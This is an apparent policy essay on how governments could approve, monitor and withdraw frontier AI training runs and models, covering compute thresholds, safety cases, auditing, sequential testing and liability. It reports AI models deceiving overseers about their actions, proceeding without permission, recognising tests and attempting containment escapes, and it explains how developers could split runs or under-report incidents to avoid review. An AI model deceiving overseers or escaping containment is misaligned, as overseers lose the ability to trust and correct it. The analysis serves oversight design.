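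Haydn Belfield, whose paper on four institutions is quoted above for its security levels, replies that only a few companies carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. They already plan these runs at length and assess the risks, so sharing the assessment with a government would add little work. That answers the complaint about paperwork better than the complaint about delay. A company with two runs a year would lose almost a quarter of the year if its computers sat idle for six weeks before each decision. But it could submit the plan while still preparing the run, and use the computers for other work while it waited. Anthropic has continued its small-scale research during its own delay.

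### What goes into the plan

A plan can cover at least seven things, and an outsider can check some of them much better than others.

| Part of the plan | What the developer states | How well an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Number of chips, dates, total operations | Well, with access to the data centre's records; less well if the run is spread over several sites |
| Data | Sources, filtering, tasks used in RL | Poorly by reading, since there is too much; random samples help |
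| Training method | Stages, code, what earns the model a reward | Fairly well for the code, poorly for its effect on the model |
| Predicted capabilities | Expected test scores at stated points | Not in advance, but easily afterwards |
| Containment | What the model can reach, and how it is isolated | Well for known weaknesses, by attacking the setup |
| Monitoring | What activity it covers, how fast staff respond | Well, by planting fake incidents |
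| Stopping conditions | Which events end the run, and who ends it | Well, by holding a drill |

A drill is a particularly easy check to run. OpenAI says its new control system can halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An overseer could give such an order without warning and time the response.

A developer can still treat a written plan as a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's call for mandatory risk assessments at the start of training but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy. The items in the table that an overseer can test by attack or drill are less vulnerable to this problem than those it can only read.

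### Predicting what a run will produce

The forecast of capabilities matters most to the decision and is the hardest part to trust. Developers can best predict how well a model will predict text. They measure this by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, and in past models it has fallen fairly steadily as developers added computing power and data.

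Dangerous abilities are harder to predict. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 60%. Steady improvement on the steps would look like a sudden jump on the whole task, and tests of the earlier model would have given almost no warning. *Certified Safe* treats such jumps as a serious safety problem, because a developer can't easily prepare for an ability it didn't expect.

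OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that forecasts are weak even for the next model in a series. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a framework that requires safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities. OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that Astra might be such a model in cybersecurity, so it was late in extending its strict monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

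Behaviour can also get worse when a developer expects it to improve. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the company cancelled in September. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI presumably did not expect this when it planned the release.

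Two cases from one company can't establish how accurate forecasts are in general. An overseer would learn more by requiring a numerical forecast before every run and comparing it with the results. The size of past errors matters as much as the forecast. Suppose the acceptable limit on some test is 100 and the developer predicts a score of 80. If past forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the model has a 97.7% chance of staying under the limit. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the chance is 84%, which is below even the 89% bar.

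A developer that wants permission has reason to forecast a low score. The overseer can counter this by requiring the run to pause for a new review if the model scores higher than predicted. A developer that forecasts a low score then gets permission more easily, but for a shorter run. The developer could still hide progress by testing its half-trained model carelessly, so someone else has to run or repeat those tests.

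### Limits on computing power

Most schemes initially use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, which avoids having to forecast what a model will be able to do. Belfield admits that a rule based on abilities would be more direct, but a government often learns what a model can do only after training, while it can know the size of a run in advance. A common threshold is now 10²⁶ operations, and runs below it are exempt from review.

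A developer can get around such a limit by splitting the training into stages. For example, it could train a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, stop, and then continue from the same weights with another 0.6 × 10²⁶. Each stage is below the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. The overseer can prevent this by counting the computation in every stage that contributed to the model's weights, and requiring permission before any stage that would take the total over the limit.

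| What the developer does | Largest single stage (× 10²⁶) | Total for the model's weights (× 10²⁶) | Does adding up catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one model in two linked stages | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Trains two models separately and merges their weights | 0.6 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Trains a small model on the answers of a larger one | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| Finds a method that needs half as much computation for what used to take 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |

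The sum should count each stage once. If a base model took 0.6 and a developer uses another 0.1 on each of two variants before merging them, the total is 0.8. Adding the two variants' totals would count the base model twice and give 1.4.

Adding up the operations from every stage of training also requires review for some developers who shouldn't need it. If somebody publishes the weights of a model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, every small firm that adapts it slightly will produce a model over the limit. The overseer could exempt small additions, say those under 0.1 × 10²⁶ operations. But a developer could then add 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations without review by splitting them into twelve stages of 0.09 × 10²⁶. So the cap on exempt additions has to apply to the total added since the last approval, not to each stage.

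The third row of the table is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The smaller model's weights start from scratch, so the larger model doesn't appear in their history. The overseer could add the computation used to produce the larger model's answers, but this hardly changes the total. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (roughly, each word) it produces, so a large model with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 billion tokens of training material uses 2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2% of the limit. Counting all the computation that trained the larger model would catch distillation, but also any small model whose training data included much machine-written text from the web. The overseer might more workably ask developers to declare deliberate distillation from a model above the limit, though that depends on honest records of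 the training data.

Efficiency gains are harder still to handle, because they let developers reach a given ability with less computation and so fall below a fixed limit without trying to evade it. Proposals disagree on which way the limit should move. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it continues to cover only the few largest runs. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 starts from a lower limit of 10²⁵ operations and covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants these criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced by thresholds based on abilities, since dangerous models will probably need less computation over time. If the purpose is to catch dangerous models and not just the largest, Anthropic has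 the better argument. A bill by US senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make any change slow, because its limit of 10²⁶ operations could move only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

OpenAI has suggested thresholds based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed one, although the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. Perplexity reflects improvements in training efficiency, which a count of operations doesn't. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come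 from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. For now, a count of operations remains the more practical trigger for a first review, as long as nobody treats a total below the limit as evidence of safety.

### Permission in stages during the run

An overseer can rely less on forecasts by approving a run in stages. The developer trains to an agreed checkpoint, saves and tests the model, and continues if the results are acceptable. Companies already do some of this voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that leading developers' policies provide for tests during training and set conditions for halting development.

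The spacing of checkpoints affects whether tests can detect an ability while it is still emerging. An early version of OpenAI's framework required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective computation doubled. Critics of longer gaps pointed out that one ability, learning a new task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Such an ability would be partly visible in at least two tests if developers tested at every doubling, but it could go from absent to complete between tests spaced a fivefold increase apart.

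A low score on a checkpoint during pretraining may be a poor guide to what the model will do later, because the model hasn't yet had the RL that would let it use its knowledge. The overseer can ask the developer to give a copy of each checkpoint a short course of RL before testing it, all in a well-isolated environment. This takes time and money and creates a model more dangerous than the original checkpoint, but without this step a low score may falsely reassure the overseer.

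Stopping a training run halfway leaves capable weights in existence. The developer will also have spent a large sum by then, so it will press much harder for permission to finish than it would have for permission to begin. Reviews at checkpoints during the run therefore work best after a serious review at the start.

OpenAI took a related approach in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run and used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. It started the large run on 28 August. Abandoning a small run wastes less compute than stopping a large one halfway, but the results of small runs have to carry over to a larger scale, so some of the forecasting problem remains.

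### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, a week after the DNS escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

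Safety cases usually concern the deployment of a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Before or during training, the developer can't describe the final system, so most of the argument has to concern the laboratory around it. OpenAI's guidelines divide it into three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

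1. Alignment: the developer removes training tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests, with limits that block further progress.
2. Containment: it isolates the model and repeatedly attacks the isolation, using models saved from its own training runs. It also stores records of the model's actions so that nobody can alter them.
3. Monitoring: it watches the model's actions live for signs of misbehaviour. An urgent alert reaches a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

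Under the guidelines, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different team member looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

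All three of these people work for OpenAI, so this is not outside approval. The written dissent is still worth copying, because it gives a busy reviewer a list of the weakest points from someone who knows the system. An outside overseer could receive both documents and hold a veto. thezvi would also like more people inside the company to have a veto, including the board and technical staff. He wants the company to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. An overseer has good reason to want this too, because blocked attempts are evidence about the model's aims, and successful ones will hopefully be too rare to learn from.

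The guidelines cover only RL, but by November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release, and that frontier training should take place without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases.

### From notification to permission

Governments could introduce outside approval gradually. On Belfield's path, developers would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Next, they would submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, including the expected abilities, security measures and testing plans, and independent assessors would comment on it. Eventually, the run would need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. The regulator would approve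 it only if confident that the risk was low.

The early steps would give the regulator practice and a record of past forecasts, which it would badly need before using a veto. They would give no protection in the meantime, and Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

He would enforce compliance by letting only companies that accept oversight assemble large numbers of advanced chips. An international agency would check each country's system, and countries without a certified one could not import the chips. He says these schemes depend on frontier training continuing to need huge, visible data centres. He would find them much less compelling if developers learned to spread training over many small sites or to train with far less computation.

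The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above set limits on computation, even if the developer had a good safety case. With such a ban, the overseer does not have to predict what a large run would produce, but it becomes more important to deal with distillation and efficiency gains, which a count of operations does not capture. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research.

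### Checking that the run follows the plan

Once a run is approved, the overseer needs to know that the developer is carrying out that run and no other. It can start by estimating the total computation from the number of chips and how long they run. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and achieves 40% of that in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. If the developer uses 40,000 chips for the whole period at the same rate, the total is 1.38 × 10²⁶, or 38% more than planned. But the overseer can't estimate the total precisely without knowing how heavily the chips were used. For 29,000 chips, the total could be 0.75 × 10²⁶ at 30% of full speed or 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 50%. The overseer therefore also needs the data centre's usage records, which Belfield proposes giving to auditors in anonymised form.

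Those records might leave out a secret run. He describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that should be idle but doesn't answer in time may be busy with something undeclared. The test doesn't show the auditor what the chip is computing. If 1% of the supposedly idle chips are in secret use, challenging 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one that is. Inspectors could then visit to check whether the chips match the records and whether anyone has tampered with them. None of this helps if the developer has chips that the overseer doesn't know about, so *Certified Safe* lists better tracking of computing power among its urgent recommendations and also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

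Counting operations can't show whether the developer used the approved data and method. To check this, the overseer could have the developer save the model at regular intervals and submit digital fingerprints of the code, the data and each saved model as the run proceeds. Afterwards, the overseer would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved model to the next on a trusted computer, and compare the results. If the developer departed from the plan in 50 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 10 intervals would have a 40% chance of revealing it, and repeating 60 would have a 95% chance. Repeating 60 would add 6% to the computation.

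The comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers. It suits pretraining better than RL. In RL, the model's own choices and the responses of outside software shape each step, so a second run may differ even if the developer did nothing wrong. The overseer would therefore have to rely more on complete, unalterable records of what the model did, and on people who can inspect them.

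The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that embedded evaluators can check in detail whether a company follows the training practices it claims. OpenAI now has some of these evaluators in place. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the assessors can get access to saved models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on questions such as whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.

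The arrangement has limits that would matter to an overseer. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi considers the access good but short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The assessors also can't stop a run, so if they found that it had departed from its plan, OpenAI would still decide whether to continue.

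## Conditional approval, monitoring and withdrawal

Besides fully approving or refusing a request, an overseer can usually ask for more evidence, allow only some users or functions, grant permission that expires, or approve a model and watch how it behaves. These options postpone part of the decision until the overseer knows more. They help only if the new evidence arrives before the harm occurs and while the overseer can still act on it.

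### When to stop testing

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone who gathers evidence piece by piece should stop. His test keeps a running total, the log likelihood ratio. For each result, the overseer divides the probability of that result from an acceptable model by its probability from an unacceptable one, and adds the natural logarithm of the answer to the total:

Λ = Σ ln [ P(result | acceptable) / P(result | unacceptable) ].

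The total starts at zero, and results that favour safety push it up. The overseer approves when it reaches an upper limit, rejects when it falls to a lower one, and orders another test in between. The limits depend on two error rates: α, the chance of approving a model that is unacceptable, and β, the chance of rejecting one that is acceptable. To a close approximation,

upper limit = ln[(1 − β)/α] and lower limit = ln[β/(1 − α)].

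With α at 1% and β at 10%, testing continues while the total lies between about −2.3 and 4.5.

In the worked example, where 95% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones pass, a pass adds 1.56 to the running total and a failure subtracts 2.77. The overseer therefore rejects a model that fails its first test, approves one that passes three in a row, and keeps testing most models with mixed results. If the errors are independent, Wald's rule approves about 0.9% of unacceptable models and rejects about 6% of acceptable ones. Requiring three passes out of three would approve slightly fewer unacceptable models (0.8%) but reject 14% of acceptable ones. Wald's rule uses an average of 1.5 tests on unacceptable models and 3.2 on acceptable ones.

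Shared errors do more damage here, because the overseer can keep adding tests. If 80% of the unacceptable models that passed the first test also pass each later one, a further pass adds only 0.17. The model needs 18 more passes to reach 4.5, but an overseer that counted each pass as 1.56 would stop after two more.

Because α isn't the share of approvals that are false, an overseer that applies the 98% bar starts the total at the logarithm of the base-rate odds and approves when the total reaches ln 50, or about 3.9.

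### When the developer pays for the tests

Wald's decision-maker pays for the tests and also lives with the result. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide these roles. In their model the developer pays for all the testing and earns the same from approval whether or not the product is safe. The overseer pays nothing for the tests, gains from a correct approval and loses from a false one. Both see every result, and the developer gives up once success looks too unlikely to justify the cost. Henry and Ottaviani compare three divisions of authority:

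1. The developer makes a single request, which the overseer must accept or refuse for good. The developer stops testing as soon as the overseer is just persuaded.
2. The overseer can refuse and wait for more evidence. It holds out for more than it strictly needs, because extra tests cost it only time. The developer, facing a longer road, gives up sooner on doubtful products.
3. The overseer commits to a standard in advance. It picks one that is stricter than the bare minimum but more lenient than what it would hold out for, so that the developer keeps testing for longer.

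Suppose an AI model has a probability q of being acceptable when testing starts, and testing ends when that probability reaches either S, where the overseer approves, or s, where the developer gives up. On average the probability drifts neither up nor down, so the chance of reaching S first is (q − s)/(S − s). The table takes q as 80% and the harm from a false approval as fifty times B, the benefit of a correct one. The values of s are invented, but their order follows the theoretical model.

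| Arrangement | Overseer approves at | Developer gives up at | Acceptable models lost | Public's average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 98.04% | 50% | 23% | 0 |
| Overseer can keep asking | 99.9% | 70% | 58% | 0.32 B |
| Committed standard | 99.5% | 60% | 37% | 0.38 B |

The developer likes the single request best, but the public gains nothing from it. Of 51 models approved at exactly the bar, 50 bring a benefit of B each and the other does 50 B of harm. Both sides prefer a committed standard to an overseer that can keep asking for tests. But the overseer will find the commitment hard to keep, because it would rather see more tests once a model reaches 99.5%.

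US drug oversight went through three stages. From 1905, the American Medical Association's council could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research. After the 1938 law, the FDA could ask for more research, and after 1962 it could set standards before trials began.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that if society counts the developer's profit as well, and testing or delay is costly enough, the single request is the best arrangement because it loses the fewest good products. In the table, leaving out the cost of testing, the developer's profit from approval would have to be more than three times the public benefit for this to hold. An overseer whose job is to protect the public has little reason to choose the single request for the sake of the developer's profit.

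The argument for a lenient standard is also weaker in AI than in Henry and Ottaviani's basic case. Leniency encourages a developer to keep testing after discouraging results, but a developer that expects billions from approval is unlikely to quit over the cost of another test. They find that when the reward is high, an overseer concerned with total welfare should commit to a stricter standard than it would later want, to discourage wasteful testing of poor candidates. It may even refuse to let testing begin. In 2013, for example, the FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications to start human trials on hold, and later authorised about half of those.

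### A standard that changes along the way

Under a fixed standard, a developer may quit just when a little encouragement would produce useful evidence. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derives the best rule for an overseer that can commit in advance to how its standard will change as results arrive. The overseer keeps the standard fixed at first. If the evidence becomes so bad that the developer would quit, the overseer lowers the standard just enough to keep it testing, and lowers it again only if the evidence reaches a new low. It never raises the standard, and past a certain point it lets the developer quit. Approved products with longer testing histories and worse interim results are therefore more likely to have been approved by mistake.

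For AI, relaxing a safety standard after bad results would mostly be reckless. Henry and Ottaviani do note that the rule never lowers the standard below the point at which approval does more harm than good. In the running example, the standard could fall from 99.5% to 98% but no further. The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because the overseer has to know when the developer is truly about to quit, and a developer with a great deal at stake would readily pretend to be.

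McClellan's second result looks more useful. It applies when the developer privately knows something about how good its product is. The overseer can offer a fast track with a low initial standard, on condition that the standard jumps up if the evidence falls to a stated level. Suppose the fast track saves a developer $100 million if it stays on, but costs it $500 million in extra tests and delay if it is removed. A developer that sees a 5% chance of removal gains $70 million on average by choosing the fast track. One that sees a 40% chance would lose $140 million on average, so it takes the ordinary route. The overseer can therefore infer from the choice something about the product that the developer would otherwise have exaggerated.

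Both models assume that test results are public and honest. McClellan points to preregistered drug trials as a case where this roughly holds. For it to hold for AI, the registers and independent testing described in earlier sections would first have to be in place.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

So far we have assumed that approval is final. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds a second phase, in which the public keeps learning about a product while people use it. This evidence costs nothing to collect, but a bad product harms people in the meantime. An ideal planner therefore sets three levels of confidence in the product. The planner abandons testing if confidence falls to the lowest level, releases the product if it rises to the highest, and withdraws the product if confidence later falls to the middle level.

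Without regulation, a real firm wouldn't follow these levels. It earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so it would skip the testing, release at once and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues consider three ways to correct this.

Liability makes a firm pay for the harm a bad product does while it is on the market. If the firm also collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm is enough, because its interests then match the public's. Usually, though, some of the benefit goes to others. Paying for all the harm would then lead the firm to give up on testing too early, release good products too late and withdraw them too soon, so the right charge is less than the full harm.

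An order to withdraw can remove the product at the same point as a suitable liability charge would. But the firm pays no charge while the product is on the market, so it has more reason than under liability to keep testing before release. Approval gives the overseer control of the release, though the firm still decides how much testing to pay for.

| Benefit of a good product that the firm can't collect | Best combination |
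|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the planner's levels, with some liability to discourage testing of poor candidates |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal, both more lenient than the planner's levels, and no liability |

They see this pattern in existing law. New drugs, whose benefits spread widely, take an average of twelve years to go from early testing to approval, and their makers rarely pay damages unless they withheld information. Aircraft makers, by contrast, face serious liability and a lighter approval process. The Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. But a handful of industries are too few to test the theory, and courts haven't applied it consistently. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval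 protects medical device makers from some lawsuits, and in 2009 that it doesn't protect drug makers.

An AI developer could use the last row of the table to argue for lenient approval and no liability, since much of the benefit of AI goes to people other than developers. The argument fails for the worst risks because it assumes that withdrawal is free, that harm builds up steadily until the product is withdrawn, and that the firm can pay whatever it owes. Henry and colleagues point out that if the harm comes as a single event, liability no longer makes the firm withdraw afterwards, because the damage is already done, so the overseer has to order the withdrawal. For a catastrophe, even that order comes too late, and most of the protection has to come from approval. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, similarly finds that liability beats advance restrictions in most of the scenarios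 he models, but that the best choice depends critically on the size of the possible harm relative to the benefit.

### From limited access to open weights

A developer can release a model in steps. It might begin with a few vetted organisations, then let anyone use the model through its own servers, and finally publish the weights. Because nobody can recall published weights, the last step needs more evidence than the first two.

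Suppose an unacceptable model would do 50 B of harm if nobody stopped it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, monitoring catches it 90% of the time, after it has done a tenth of that harm, and never leads the overseer to withdraw an acceptable model. The expected harm from an unacceptable model is then 0.9 × 5 B + 0.1 × 50 B, or 9.5 B. Suppose also that publishing the weights of an acceptable model brings a benefit of 1.2 B instead of B, because people can study and adapt it.

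| Decision | Extra harm if unacceptable | Extra benefit if acceptable | Probability needed | Independent passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server access instead of no release | 9.5 B | B | 90.5% | 1 |
| Open weights instead of no release | 50 B | 1.2 B | 97.7% | 2 |
| Open weights instead of server access | 40.5 B | 0.2 B | 99.5% | 3 |

The last column uses the test and the 80% base rate from the worked example. A single pass justifies server access. A second pass would justify publishing the weights if the only alternative were to release nothing, but server access provides most of the benefit at a fraction of the risk. Publishing the weights therefore requires a third pass, or equally strong evidence from the model's use on the servers.

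These figures depend heavily on the monitoring. If it caught only half of the unacceptable models, server access would need a probability of 96.5%, and one pass would no longer be enough. The overseer also cannot undo some harm by ending server access. A user who has obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them, and a thief may already have the weights.

Limiting the number of users doesn't by itself justify a lower standard for approval. If a trial with a tenth of the users brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, the ratio is unchanged. The trial helps if the overseer learns from it, or if the excluded users would have caused more than their share of the harm. For biological weapons, vetting keeps out the most dangerous users while legitimate laboratories still get most of the benefit. But a clean record among vetted laboratories is almost no evidence of what attackers would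 do with the same model. Before opening access to everyone, the overseer needs skilled testers to make new attacks on the safeguards, even if the first stage passed without incident. Limits on functions have the same drawback, because a trial without a risky tool gives no evidence about the model with it.

### Taking a model back

Withdrawal is rarely free. Companies build products around a model, and hospitals or public offices may come to rely on it. Let K be the cost to users of losing it. If the model's remaining benefit is B and its remaining harm L, the overseer should withdraw it only when the probability p that it is acceptable satisfies

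p < (L − K) / (L + B).

If L is 50 times B and K is zero, the overseer should withdraw the model whenever p drops below 98%. The threshold falls to 88% if K is 5 times B, and to 59% if K is 20 times B. It may therefore be right to keep a model in use even if nobody would approve it now.

The overseer should also count this loss when first deciding whether to approve a model. In the server example, including a loss K of 20 B each time the overseer withdraws a dangerous model raises the expected loss from 9.5 B to 27.5 B and the bar from 90.5% to 96.5%. So dependence can cancel most of the advantage of being able to withdraw a model. It also gives a developer that expects trouble a reason to sign up important users quickly.

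In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study this problem for activities that are costly to undo, such as mergers, and find that a regulator should sometimes commit not to review them again. Such a commitment would be much harder to justify for an AI overseer, because people keep finding new ways to use and misuse a model after its release.

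Politics also makes withdrawal harder. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that "constituencies form faster than evidence", using a US scheme for sharing radio spectrum as its example. In aviation, withdrawal can come late. Henry and colleagues report that the FAA rarely grounds aircraft. It grounded the DC-10 in 1979 after an accident with more than 270 casualties, then let it fly again when investigators blamed maintenance. The government grounded the 737 MAX after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Neither the manufacturers nor the airlines withdrew these aircraft voluntarily. The next section covers an AI case, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5.

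An overseer can keep K down by planning for withdrawal from the start. It could require the developer to keep an older model running as a replacement, and require hospitals and similar users to practise switching to it. Permission that expires also helps. Under open-ended permission, a model that now looks 93% likely to be acceptable stays in use if K is 5 B, because the overseer has to justify removing it. If the permission runs out after a year, the developer has to justify keeping the model in use, and users have had a year's notice that it might go. But some users won't adopt a model they could lose so soon, and the rest will assume that renewal is a formality unless the overseer sometimes refuses.

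### Why incident reports go missing

Monitoring a model after release works only if the overseer learns what goes wrong. Carpenter and Ezell describe how drug regulators combine inspections, companies' reports of adverse events and their own searches of medical databases, and can then change a drug's label or remove it from sale. In 2023, a US advisory committee called for a similar reporting system for AI.

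Even for drugs, the reports are patchy. Companies must tell the FDA about adverse events, and patients and doctors can report them directly, but Henry and colleagues say the system is full of reporting problems and its data can't reliably establish what caused an event. In lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, courts found that the manufacturer had not adequately warned doctors of heart risks it had learned about.

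An AI developer has a similar motive and more control over the evidence. Suppose an acceptable model causes 10 reportable incidents a month, an unacceptable one causes 30, and the overseer reviews any model with more than 20. If the developer of the unacceptable model reports only half of its incidents, the overseer sees 15 and doesn't review the model. The developer can do this without falsifying anything, by defining "incident" narrowly, settling complaints in confidence or keeping its logs for a shorter time. Victims may not report the incidents either, because someone defrauded with the help of a model may never learn that a model was involved. Once the weights are public, no developer holds a full set of logs.

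Liability law can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to look for risks. In Britain, a drug manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Applied to AI, where developers do much of the science, that defence could reward them for not looking. US law holds drug companies responsible for risks they should have known about, which removes some of that incentive. An overseer could go further by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and by collecting reports from cloud companies, business customers and the developer's staff. If the developer reports far fewer incidents than these sources do, that is a reason for a review.

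### Losses larger than the developer's assets

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million. If it expects a profit of $2 billion, it will release the model. Henry and colleagues cite economic research showing that where those who cause harm can escape paying for it, liability works better combined with regulation in advance.

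Compulsory insurance would solve the problem if insurers could cover the full loss, because the premium would be at least $10 billion and the developer would drop the model. But insurers' assets are limited too. If together they could cover $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion. The developer would still release the model, even after adding its own $500 million of expected loss. Insurance could nonetheless improve safety for smaller harms, provided that insurers inspect developers and charge careful ones less. If premiums did not depend on how a developer behaved, the developer would lose much of its reason to be careful. But insurers would have to set these prices without a long record of past losses.

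With a bond, the developer deposits money before the release and forfeits it if the model causes serious harm. The money can't be spent or paid out to shareholders before a claim arrives, but the deposit is limited to what the developer and its backers can raise. A large bond is also expensive for safe developers. If tying up money costs 5% a year, a $50 billion bond costs $2.5 billion a year even when the model is safe, which is more than the expected profit in the example.

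Another possibility is to charge the developer for warning signs while it can still pay. If one in every 100 incidents of a certain kind would turn into a $1 trillion disaster, a charge of $10 billion per incident would make the developer pay for the full expected harm. Someone would have to estimate that ratio from very little evidence. The developer would also save $10 billion for every incident it hid, so the charge would work only for incidents that outsiders can detect without relying on the developer's reports.

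## Legal powers to block AI models, and how they have been used

Of the United States, the European Union and China, only China requires developers to get permission before they offer an AI model to the public. US officials nevertheless intervened in three releases in 2026, once with a legal order and twice, apparently, through pressure alone.

| Power | Who can block a model | Evidence | Timing | Appeal |
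|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal White House requests | Nobody, in law | Unpublished | Before wider access | None |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Whatever the department finds sufficient | Before or after release | Within the department, with limited review by courts |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | None |
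| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | The company's own controls and an auditor it hires | During training and deployment | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluation | Normally after release | EU courts |
| China's filing rules | Cyberspace Administration of China | The developer's self-assessment and regulators' tests | Before public release | General administrative law |

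### The objection to wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in early April 2026, and at first let only about 50 companies and organisations use it. Later that month it proposed adding roughly 70 more, and White House officials told the company they opposed the plan. All public information about this objection comes from anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* cites people familiar with the matter. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, report that one administration official confirmed the opposition and that Anthropic declined to comment. Neither report describes a legal order against the expansion.

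The officials gave security as their main reason, which was fair. A small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to a source and documents that Bloomberg saw. Some officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. That concern reflected the government's interests as a customer and was unrelated to whether wider access was safe. An overseer that also wants priority access to a model has a reason to limit other organisations' access.

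### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a review process for AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

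The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a previous draft allowed 90 days and an early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

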